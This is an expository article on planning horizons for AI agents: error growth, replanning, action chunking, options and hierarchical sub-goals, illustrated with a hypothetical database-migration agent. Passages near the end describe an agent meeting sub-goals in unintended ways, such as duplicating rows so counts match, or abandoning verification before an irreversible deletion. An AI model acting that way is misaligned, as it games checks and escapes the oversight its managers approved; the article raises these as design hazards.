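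Of the three plans, the one with the evenly spaced grid had predicted water levels that followed the full-resolution plan most closely, but it led to the highest costs. A manager who judged the plans by how sensible the week looked would have picked the most expensive one, and anyone who reviews plans could make the same mistake.

Shin and Zavala couldn't use their theorem to rank the grids numerically, so the evidence for this grid is the simulation. They also left out the plant's charge for peak demand. Such a charge typically depends on the highest power draw in the whole billing period. Every minute shares that variable, so a distant afternoon could affect what the plant should do now.

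### A detailed model nearby and a simple one far away

The agent can also use a simpler model for the far part of the plan, which is closer to what the database agent does when it moves from commands to goals. *Multi-Timescale Model Predictive Control for Slow-Fast Systems* (Schroth, Morton and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. Its controller uses a full model for the first steps and then switches to a reduced one, and the steps get longer as the plan extends further ahead. For a wheeled robot, the full model includes the motor currents and the reduced one doesn't. For a flexible robotic trunk with 16 links, the reduced model treats the tip as a single point with mass.

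| Simulated robot | Steps in the full plan | Steps in the coarse plan | Of which detailed | Speed-up | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 1,000 | 80 | 21 | 16× | 0.05% |
| Drone with a hanging load | 150 | 75 | 33 | 3.3× | 0.29% |
| Robotic trunk | 40 | 25 | 8 | 5.4× | 0.091% |

The drone example shows why both parts are necessary. The drone had to fly to a target while keeping a fragile load steady on a stiff spring. When Schroth and colleagues shortened the look-ahead from 1.5 seconds to 1 second and kept the full model, the drone steadied the load but overshot the target, and its score on the control objective was about 6% worse. When they kept the 1.5-second look-ahead but used a reduced model throughout, with a rigid rod in place of the spring, the load kept swinging and the score was about 17% worse. The drone needed the longer look-ahead to avoid overshooting,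 and it needed the detailed model of the spring only in the near part of the plan.

They warn that a controller with long steps checks its constraints only at the points on its grid, so a planned path can pass through an obstacle. One point can be in front of a wall and the next behind it, and neither violates a constraint. The same could happen to the database agent if its plan described only the end of each week. On the first Friday both systems are running, and on the second only the new one is. Both states are acceptable, but the plan doesn't rule out a night in between when the old copy is gone and nobody has checked the new one.

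Schroth and colleagues chose where to switch models by comparing many switch points with the full-resolution controller, a search that could take several hours per robot. This search is impossible for an office task that happens once, because there is no full-resolution run to compare with. Schroth and colleagues also describe stability guarantees for the combined method as an open challenge.

Planners that learn from recorded behaviour give more mixed evidence. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plan appears. The planner in *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves more noise in the later steps of the plan, so only the first action is completely clear. It then sharpens the rest a little each time the agent takes a step. On average, it made decisions 11 times as fast as one standard planner and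 24.8 times as fast as another. Its average score on simulated walking and running tasks was 79.4, between the standard planners' scores of 77.5 and 81.8.

Stambaugh and Rao (2025), in *Mixed-Density Diffuser*, instead space the planned states more widely later in the plan. On robot-arm kitchen tasks, this raised the average score from 83.8 for an evenly spaced planner to 87.4. However, the evenly spaced planner reached 86.6 once they widened all its gaps, so most of the improvement didn't depend on having more detail nearby. In one maze task, the reverse arrangement, with more detail at the far end, beat every other planner they compared. The robot in that task gets no reward until it reaches the target, so the observability condition may fail there because straying isn't penalized along the way. Stambaugh and Rao leave the result for future work.

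### When a distant detail decides today's action

All of this assumes that the agent can recover. In the worked example, the agent can ignore a disturbance ten steps away because it can still respond nine steps from now. If it can't respond later, the distance is no longer a reason to ignore the disturbance.

Suppose the database agent can delete the old copy today, or keep it until the end of the project with a total of 5 hours of upkeep. Before then, the finance team will run a report that may use a column missing from the new database. If the agent has kept the old copy, it can fill in the column in 2 hours. If it has deleted the copy but a backup exists, it can restore the copy in 3 hours and then fill in the column. If there is no backup either, someone has to reconstruct the data from paper invoices, which takes 200 hours.

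| Choice today | Hours if the report needs the column | Hours if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old copy | 7 | 5 |
| Delete it, with a backup | 5 | 0 |
| Delete it, without a backup | 200 | 0 |

If there is a backup, deleting is the better choice whatever the report needs, so the agent can leave the report out of today's plan. Without a backup, the right choice today depends entirely on one column in the report. The report's date isn't in the table, so this detail matters as much if the report runs in the last week as if it runs tomorrow.

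The agent also doesn't have to be confident that the column matters. If there is no backup, it should keep the old copy when the chance that the column matters is higher than about 2.5%. If the chance is 10%, keeping the copy takes 5.2 hours on average. Spending an hour today to find out what the report uses would bring the average down to 1.7 hours, so it is worth doing even though the detail may be weeks away.

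A deadline can have the same effect. Say the agent can use a test server for 8 hours a day over ten days, or 80 hours in total, and another team asks to borrow it for 4 hours today. If the remaining tests take 76 hours, the agent can agree. If the last test, on day ten, takes 4 hours longer than expected, the tests fill all 80 hours and the agent has to refuse. An extra 4 hours on day two would matter just as much. With only 60 hours of tests, the agent could lend the server even if a test took 4 hours longer, because the later days would have room for the extra work.

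Both examples break the controllability condition. After the deletion, no action brings the data back, and an agent already using every available hour has no action left to correct an error. The theorems for nonlinear systems also cover only small changes in problems whose objective functions and equations vary smoothly. Whether to delete a database is a yes-or-no choice, and much of what an office agent discovers halfway through a task changes the problem by more than a small amount.

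### What has to stay in the plan

A rough test for any distant detail is to ask what it would cost to learn it only on arrival. Next Thursday's commands pass easily, since the agent can write them next Thursday. Some details fail the test, and they belong in the plan however far away they are:

- **Irreversible steps and the facts that would make them mistakes.** "Delete the old copy" is too coarse. "Delete the old copy once finance has confirmed that its reports run" is good enough, and no longer.
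- **Deadlines and shared limits with little slack**, with an estimate of how much the remaining work will use.
- **Choices that every stage depends on**, such as the date format.
- **Conditions that must hold between stages**, such as having one complete, verified copy of the data at all times.
- **Work whose benefit comes after the window ends**, like the repair of the nightly import, unless a terminal condition covers it.

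For the database move, all of this would fit on a page. But the agent has to find these details before it can keep them, and a coarse plan can hide them. A goal such as "retire the old system" might include deleting the data, cancelling a licence and closing the accounts of the only people who understand the old tables. An agent that never breaks the goal into steps won't know that any of them is irreversible.

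One remedy is for the agent to expand the distant plan once in full at the start, search it for items like those above, and discard the rest. This saves less computation, but the manager still has only a page to read. The search will miss things, because the agent doesn't yet know what it will find in the old tables. If an irreversible step first appears in the plan on the day the agent intends to take it, that alone is a reason to stop and ask.

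## Does replanning stop prediction errors from building up?

Replanning stops prediction errors from building up, because each observation replaces the agent's guess about the current state with a measurement. Whether the work stays on course still depends on how the agent responds to what it observes, and a bad response can do more harm than not observing at all.

### How a small error grows

Suppose the agent's model is wrong by at most ε on each step, and the system stretches any existing difference between two states by at most a factor L per step. Let $e_n$ be the gap between the predicted and actual state after n steps without an observation. The next step stretches that gap and adds a new error, so $e_{n+1} \le L e_n + \varepsilon$. Starting from $e_0 = 0$, this gives

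$$e_n \ \le\ \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) \ =\ \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply nε when L is 1. With ε at 0.01, the limits are:

| | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 steps | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| After 20 steps | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| In the long run | 0.10 | no limit | no limit |

An agent that observes every five steps starts each prediction from a measured state. With L at 1.2, its prediction error grows to at most 0.07 before each observation resets it to zero, or to the measurement error. Without observations, the error could reach 1.87 over 20 steps.

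But observing that the system is 0.07 away from where the agent meant it to be doesn't correct the deviation. Only an action can do that, and five more steps at L = 1.2 multiply whatever deviation is left by 2.49. Each new plan therefore has to remove more than 60% of it. If a plan removes only half, the deviation can keep growing from one plan to the next, even though the agent knows exactly how large it is. An agent that replans after every step needs to remove only a little more than a sixth each time, which is the main argument for short commitments when the model is inaccurate.

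### Reliability per step

In office work a step is often just right or wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the longest task an agent can complete with success rate s:

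$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task if each step is 99% reliable, and the same chance of completing a 693-step task if each step is 99.9% reliable, so a small gain in reliability can make much longer tasks possible.

These are execution errors: the agent may have predicted everything correctly and then typed the wrong table name. Replanning more often doesn't change the 37% success rate unless the agent notices its mistakes and can repair them. If it notices 80% of them and can repair 80% of those, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.36%, and 100 steps succeed about 70% of the time. If it notices only 20%, the success rate is 43%, however often it replans.

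How many of its errors an agent notices depends partly on its environment. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an updated version of METR's time-horizon paper, the researchers read transcripts of failed runs by an older and a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, or where they had to seek out relevant information. The database agent gets clear feedback when a command crashes, but none from the swap of days and months.

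### Planning with a poor model

An agent with a poor model can also shorten its look-ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can improve its decisions, even with unlimited computation. The agent in the paper estimates its model from n observations of each action in each state, finds the best policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) for that model, and uses the policy in the real environment.

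They set the planning horizon with a discount factor γ, which shrinks the value of a reward by γ for every step of delay. This corresponds to looking about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so a γ of 0.99 means about 100 steps. Written in terms of H, their limit on how much the agent loses compared with the best possible policy is

$$R_{\max}\,(H_{\text{true}} - H)\ +\ 2R_{\max}\,H^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_H|}{\delta}}.$$

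The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $H_{\text{true}}$ is the horizon over which rewards count, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_H|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon H under some model.

The first term is the loss from planning only H steps ahead, which shrinks as H grows. The second is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, which grows at least as fast as the square of H. If we treat the logarithm as constant, the H that minimises the sum grows with the square root of n, so doubling it takes about four times as much data.

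The explanation is overfitting. At the shortest horizon, the only possible policy is to take the largest immediate reward. At a long horizon, almost any policy is optimal under some model, so the agent can easily pick one that looks good only because of chance patterns in its data. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions each. The best planning horizon could be shorter than the true one, and it tended to lengthen as the agent got more data.

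In these experiments, a long planning horizon can make the agent's decisions worse even though the agent observes its state after every action. Each observation corrects the agent's estimate of its state but doesn't change its model. But the stability results can require a long horizon. A designer who faces both constraints could use a short horizon with a good terminal condition, provided that the condition doesn't come from the same poor model.

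Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) applied a similar idea to training in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their agent learns a model of its environment and then practises inside it. The model's errors would compound if it simulated a whole task, so each simulation starts from a state the agent has really visited and runs for only k steps.

"When to Trust Your Model" (Janner et al., 2019) first derives a theoretical bound so pessimistic that, taken literally, the best number of simulated steps, k, is zero, meaning the agent shouldn't use the model at all. The paper then measures how well the model predicts outcomes under new behaviour and adds that measurement to the bound. Under the revised bound, simulation helps when the model's error per step is smaller than the amount by which the agent's policy has changed since it collected the data. With short simulations, the agent learned faster than earlier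 model-based methods and ended up about as good as the best model-free methods.

Later work has mostly refined this. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed simulation length with a test of whether the model is still accurate enough, because simulations from some starting states leave the region where it is accurate sooner than others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes learned models as often accurate over short horizons and unreliable over long ones. It reports that once a model is good enough, the training data often contains 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, but the real steps remain essential for limiting the model's bias.

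### When looking more often makes things worse

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, shows that frequent observation isn't enough. Such a policy may look after every action, and its mistakes can still grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose it has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step in situations like those the expert demonstrated. After its first mistake it is somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps in a task of length T is then at most

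$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Ross and Bagnell identified this problem in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which they wrote with Gordon, proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and training the learner again. With this feedback, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T.

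Robotics researchers have since found an easier remedy: observing less often. In action chunking, a policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out without observing again. By the argument from model error, this longer commitment should make the errors worse.

A small change to the earlier example shows how observing less often can help. Suppose the equipment damps deviations by itself, leaving 0.9 of any deviation after each step. Suppose also that the learned policy reacts wrongly to unfamiliar states, adding 0.3 of any deviation it observes in the same direction. The error is still 0.01 per step. If the policy observes every step, L is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the deviation can reach 1.87 after 20 steps and keep growing. If it observes every five steps and reacts only on the first of them, five steps multiply a deviation by $1.2 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.79$, and the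 deviation never passes 0.25. Observing every third step is also enough to stop the growth, because $1.2 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.97$ is below 1, but observing every second step isn't, because $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$.

If the policy reacted correctly and removed 0.3 of the deviation each time, L would be 0.6 and looking at every step would keep the deviation below 0.025. If the equipment itself multiplied deviations by 1.2, they would grow while the agent acted without looking. So longer commitment helps when the system settles by itself and the agent's corrections are bad.

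Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a general version of this. They assume the system is open-loop stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially while the actions stay fixed. Many robots nearly meet this condition because a fast low-level controller holds the arm at the position the policy specifies. Even in a stable system, a learned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task if it doesn't use chunking. With chunks above a certain length, the total error stays within a constant multiple of the policy's error on the expert's demonstrations, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. No such guarantee is possible for unstable systems. For those, they recommend adding noise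 while the expert is acting so that the training data include the expert's recoveries.

The gains in practice are large. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained robot policies on human demonstrations and compared ways of running them. These are some of their success rates in simulation, in per cent:

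| Tasks | Newest observation, every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

The delayed policies choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. On the Libero tasks they did about as well as chunks or better, so the benefit there can't come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation comes from a time when the robot had drifted less, so it is closer to what the policy saw in training. For smooth systems, they prove the same limit on error growth for both methods. Ignoring constants, the limit is $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for a delay or chunk of k steps in a task of T steps, compared with $2^T$ in the worst case for a policy that uses the newest observation.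 For 20 steps and a k of 10, these values are 121 and about a million.

The Tool Hang task needed a further change, and randomly varying the delay closed most of the gap. The paper attributes this to averaging over many slightly different predictors. Random delays also matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm.

Part of the benefit applies only to policies that imitate people. Human demonstrators often pause, for instance after gripping a drawer handle, and a policy whose only input is the current observation can't determine how long the pause has lasted. An office agent that doesn't imitate human timing wouldn't get this part of the benefit.

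Few robots seem to meet the stability assumption everywhere. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action in twelve simulated tasks and followed the deviation for 24 steps. With the remaining actions fixed, the deviation shrank by at least half for at most 5.5% of starting states in any set of tests, and at least doubled for between 3% and 31%. Most of the growth came early. In one lifting task, 21% of states counted as unstable over 24 steps, but 70% did over the first eight, so a short chunk can end while the error is still growing.

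When the policy replanned at every step, errors often stopped clearly growing but rarely began to clearly shrink. Such policies are trained mostly on successful demonstrations and get little training in recovering from errors. Goyal followed one error at a time and didn't measure how chunk length affected task success, so the results don't establish which length is best.

The database agent could overreact in the same way. If it counts rows while a copy is still running, it will find too few. If it then starts the copy again instead of waiting for the first one to finish, it may create thousands of duplicates. Before shortening the commitment, a designer should test what the agent does when it finds something half done.

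### Language models on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If the model had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, the drop below 50% would have taken 69 turns.

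They argue that a model is more likely to make errors when the conversation contains its earlier ones. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect with a correct history, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Models that reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that don't reason, removing old turns from the conversation helped, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

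Such a model could make more errors when it replans from its own transcript, because the transcript contains its earlier mistakes. The harness can reduce this risk by starting each plan from a fresh measurement of the database instead of the agent's account of what it has done.

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about 99.99% reliability per step. Newer models probably do better than these 2025 ones, but adding numbers is much easier than most office work.

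Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data on realistic tasks roughly fit a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need, which would mean that an agent becomes neither more nor less likely to fail as it goes on. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the length an agent can manage 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can manage half the time. METR measured a ratio of a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its updated paper puts the ratio at between a quarter and a sixth. A constant rate would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, as if failing any one part of a task ended it.

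Ord changed position in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as the task proceeds, and falls faster for humans than for AI agents.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that these curves can't show how the risk of failure changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 10%. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. After ten minutes most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is 3.5%, though no single task has become safer. The average could follow the same curve even if the risk rose within every task.

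Zhao then ran a more direct test that had a model work through a chain of small calculations. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right less often when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48, by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect.

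Both are small open models, and the task is artificial. Still, the results suggest that giving an agent only the next part of a job could make that part go better, even if nobody reviews the work between parts. The agent would then need a short version of its coarse long-term plan, without the material for later stages.

### What replanning cannot repair

Planning more often won't correct a mistaken belief that an agent uses in every new plan. The heater agent in the room with the open window could have corrected its model by comparing its predictions with the thermometer readings. Now suppose the model is right but the thermometer reads one degree too high. The agent heats the room to 19 degrees, reads 20, and concludes that its prediction was correct. It will repeat this error however often it replans, until someone checks the thermometer against a second one.

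An error in the date format could go unnoticed in the same way. If the agent reads the converted dates back with the code that converted them, the check will pass every evening even if the dates are wrong. Comparing a few records with the original invoices would reveal the error. According to the proposal, a wrong guess about dates should lose only a day's work, but that depends on a daily check that could expose the guess. If the first such check comes on day eight, eight days' work is lost, even if the agent has drawn up a new plan every morning.

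Replanning also can't undo damage already done. Committing to only a short part of the plan at a time helps when harm builds up gradually, as with a script that corrupts a few hundred records an hour, but not when a single command deletes the old copy.

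## What does hierarchical reinforcement learning show?

Agents that work towards sub-goals often do much better on long tasks than agents that pursue only the final goal, but badly chosen sub-goals can make them perform worse. Much of the evidence comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, and the hierarchical version splits the agent into two levels. Every c steps, the high level sets a sub-goal, which is an intermediate state for the low level to reach. The low level chooses the individual actions.

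*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studies a simulated four-legged robot with two levels of control. Every 10 steps, the high level picks a new position on the floor as a sub-goal, so its commitment length c is 10 steps. The low level moves the joints and gets more reward the closer the robot is to that position. The high level's reward is the total task reward over the 10 steps. The high level doesn't have to look ahead, because it can be a learned mapping from situations to sub-goals that uses no model or plan.

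### Options

Stages of real work don't all last 10 steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined a more flexible unit called an option, which has three parts:

- a set of states in which the agent can start it
- a policy, which gives the action for each state along the way
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

The task "copy the order history" could be an option that starts once the new database has an empty table for it. Its policy would handle ordinary surprises, for instance by waiting if another copy job is already running. It would stop once the row counts match or three hours have passed. Unlike a fixed list of commands, an option reacts to each new observation. A manager could also check when it starts and stops without reading the commands it runs.

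Options can also speed up planning. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent has to cross a grid of four rooms, and the planner works outwards from the goal to calculate how good each cell is. After two rounds of calculation using only single moves, most cells still had no useful value. With options for walking to each room's doorways, two rounds were enough to find the best route from every cell. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it, so the planner needed single moves as well.

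### Dropping an option early

An agent doesn't have to finish an option it has started. Let μ be its rule for choosing options, and suppose it is in state s, partway through option o. $Q^\mu(s,o)$ is the total reward it can expect if it finishes o and then follows μ. $V^\mu(s)$ is what it can expect if it stops now and lets μ choose again. Sutton and colleagues consider an agent μ′ that uses the same rule but may drop o whenever

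$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s).$$

Their interruption theorem shows that $V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^\mu(s)$ in every state, with strict inequality wherever there is some chance of an interruption ahead.

The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt only its first option and then finishes all the others. It interrupts only when doing so raises its expected reward, and otherwise acts as it would have without the ability to interrupt. It therefore does at least as well as an agent that never interrupts. The same argument then applies to the second option, the third and so on.

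Suppose the customer records can be in three states, unconverted, converted and moved, and the reward is minus the hours worked. In the unconverted state, the agent's only option is to move the records by hand, which takes 1 hour to convert the dates and 5 hours to copy the tables one by one. In the converted state, the agent can also start a 2-hour bulk copy, and μ picks this option whenever it makes a choice in that state.

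| State | Value of finishing the move by hand | Value of choosing again |
|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | −6 | −6 |
| Converted | −5 | −2 |

An agent that always finishes its options takes 6 hours, while one that interrupts them drops the manual option after the first hour and takes 3.

The theorem assumes that both values are correct. If the bulk tool keeps crashing and takes 8 hours, an agent that expects it to take 2 will switch and spend 9 hours in total instead of 6. The values must also include any time added by switching. If abandoning the manual copy left 4 hours of cleanup, choosing again would be worth −6, and the agent should carry on.

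This is the closest thing to a formal argument for keeping commitments revisable. Interrupting takes little extra computation, because the agent only compares numbers it has already computed. In a navigation example, Sutton and colleagues' agent took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark on its route and 474 when it could interrupt. The best possible route took 425. In another example, sliding an object from one point to another took more than 200 steps if it had to come to rest halfway, and 121 with interruption.

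In both cases the agent saved time by not fully reaching its intermediate targets. This is harmless if the targets only help with navigation, but a manager may have approved a plan because it included a particular target. If the plan is to verify the new copy and then delete the old one, an interrupting agent might abandon the verification halfway because deleting now looks better. Interruption doesn't change which states an option can start in, so the designer can prevent this by allowing the deletion to start only in states where the verification has passed.

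### Why sub-goals help

HIRO, a two-level system from 2018, solved tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. Director, from 2022, applied a similar idea to raw images. Nachum and colleagues found that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration, meaning the variety of things an agent tries while it learns, rather than from long-range planning.

The study compared HIRO with an ordinary single-level agent on four tasks in which the four-legged robot had to get through a maze, push a block, or do both. The single-level agent was trained alongside HIRO, with 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. If sub-goals made learning easier, this agent should have done worse than HIRO. When it learned from rewards added up over three steps at a time, it did about as well as HIRO on three of the tasks and slightly worse on the fourth.

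Nachum and colleagues then replaced the hierarchy with two simpler exploration methods. One method had five single-level agents take turns at random. The other switched between an agent that pursued the task and one that headed for random positions. Each method matched the hierarchical system on three of the four tasks.

Exploration can't explain the results in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), because its agents learn only from recorded behaviour. This matters for oversight, since an agent moving a live database shouldn't be trying things out, and hierarchy would be much less relevant if it only helped agents explore. The paper tested standard methods on four hard simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of these methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the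 hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Larger models didn't solve the problem.

Park and colleagues identify two difficulties with long tasks. The first is that many of these methods estimate the value of one step from their own estimate for the next, so errors build up along the chain of estimates. Adding up the recorded rewards over many steps before relying on an estimate shortens the chain, and this doesn't require a hierarchy. The second is that the right action can depend on a distant goal in a complicated way. A high level that picks a nearby sub-goal gives the low level something simpler to learn, and on the cube task the agents needed this to succeed at all. A method that addressed both was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all.

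*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from short stretches of a task can make the best policy indistinguishable from worse ones, even with unlimited data. The five-day window similarly hid the benefit of repairing the nightly import.

### Sub-goals in learned models

In 2026 several groups combined sub-goals with receding horizon planning, using models learned from images. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), an encoder turns each camera image into a vector, a long list of numbers. A low-level model predicts how single actions will change this vector, and a high-level model predicts the effect of a chunk of actions in one step. The high-level planner searches for a series of chunks that it predicts will end near an image of the goal. The first state it predicts in that series becomes the sub-goal. The low-level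 planner then searches for actions that lead to the sub-goal, and both levels replan as new observations arrive.

On a real robot arm, this planner picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of 50 trials. A single-level planner with the same low-level model never succeeded. It always chose actions to make the scene look more like the goal image, but to move a cup the arm must first grasp it, which can take the arm further from its final position. When the researchers gave the single-level planner a picture of the grasp as an intermediate target, its success rate rose from 0% to 80%, which shows that its model was good enough and it had lacked only the sub-goal.

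The high-level model also made better long-range predictions. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, but beyond 1.5 seconds, one large step by the high-level model was more accurate than a series of small steps by the low-level model. A coarse model can therefore predict the distant future more accurately than a detailed one, and this advantage is separate from the fact that distant details have less influence on the present action.

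Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, let each level learn its own way of describing the world. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached the goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. Most of this gain needed sub-goals, which worked best together with the upper levels' more abstract descriptions. Those descriptions may explain part of the gain because they represent the goal more usefully, as a place to reach instead of an exact posture. But a single-level planner that measured its distance to the goal in these abstract terms succeeded only 22% of the time. A three-level planner that used one shared description at all three levels succeeded a little over half as often as the full system.

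Sub-goals also gave the low level a better signal of progress. In recordings of successful runs, the measured distance to the final goal sometimes stalled or rose, while the distance to the next sub-goal fell much more steadily. Stability proofs rely on a quantity that falls in this way, but here the fall was only observed, not guaranteed. More levels weren't always better, since a fourth lowered success in the maze to 63%.

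### Bad sub-goals

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a high level that generates sub-goals to an existing planner. On PushT, the block-pushing task, success fell from 52.7% to 38.7% with the goal 50 steps away. When they replaced the generated sub-goals with real states from recorded runs, success rose to 73.3%, so the low level could follow good sub-goals.

The fault lay in the high level's search. It chose plans that its model predicted would end very close to the goal, but the first sub-goal on the way was often one that the low level couldn't usefully aim for. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a general hazard, since a planner that optimises inside a learned model is in effect searching for the model's errors. Caselli and colleagues improved the sub-goals by keeping the search close to chunks of actions from the training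 data. They then compared replanning the sub-goals during the run with fixing the whole list at the start. These are the success rates, in per cent, with the best settings they found for each method:

| Distance to the goal | No sub-goals | Sub-goals replanned | Sub-goals fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 52.7 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
| 75 steps | 18.0 | 32.7 | 22.0 |

Sticking to the list of sub-goals worked better at 50 steps, but revising it worked better at 75 steps, where the list had to stay useful for longer. The low level kept replanning in both cases. The result at 50 steps doesn't contradict the interruption theorem, which covers an agent that switches only when correct values favour switching. This planner drew up new sub-goals on a schedule, using an unreliable model, without checking that they were better than the old ones.

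The high level can set a sensible sub-goal that the low level can't reach. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the high level describes each chunk of actions with a few numbers. Using more numbers let it propose more elaborate moves, but made the resulting sub-goals harder for the low level to reach. Four numbers worked best on the robot arm.

Another problem arises when both levels learn at once. Early in training, the high level might set a goal three metres to the left, and the robot falls over trying to reach it. The high level learns not to set such goals, but this lesson is outdated once the low level has learned to walk. Learning from recordings avoids this problem, but then the high level learns what was possible in the recordings rather than what its own low level can do. A company that switched to a different model for carrying out the database commands could have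 the same problem, because the planner would have learned what fits into a day from the old model.

The low level can also meet a sub-goal in a way nobody intended. In the design that Nachum and colleagues studied, the low level's reward depends only on the robot's position, so nothing discourages it from knocking things over on the way. The upper levels of the maze planner by Zhang and colleagues don't track how the robot's legs are placed, so many different postures would presumably meet their sub-goals. The database agent could make the row counts match by copying some rows twice. These examples follow from how the systems work and aren't experimental findings, but they are another reason to write down the conditions that must hold between stages.

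### Can a reviewer read the sub-goals?

Sub-goals help a reviewer only if the reviewer can read them. The planners that learn from images store their sub-goals as vectors, which people can't read, but a separate network called a decoder can turn the vectors into pictures. Caselli and colleagues used a decoder to diagnose their planner. Its bad sub-goals came out blurred and in the wrong place, and they became sharper after the fix. But in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, blurred pictures often showed the right contact or direction of movement, which was enough for planning, so a reviewer who rejected every blurred sub-goal would reject some good ones. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, still lists interpretable sub-goals as an open research opportunity.

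Sub-goals in ordinary language don't need a decoder, and they can work well. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues used language from people solving tasks in a simulated 3D world to teach an agent what sub-goals look like. The agent did better than both an agent that copied expert behaviour and a hierarchy that invented its own sub-goals. In *Hi Robot* (2025), the high level gives the low level short commands in words, such as to pick up a particular snack. The user can speak up at any moment, and the high level immediately works out a new command. Here a person's objection triggers the interruption, so it can happen even when the agent's own values favour carrying on.

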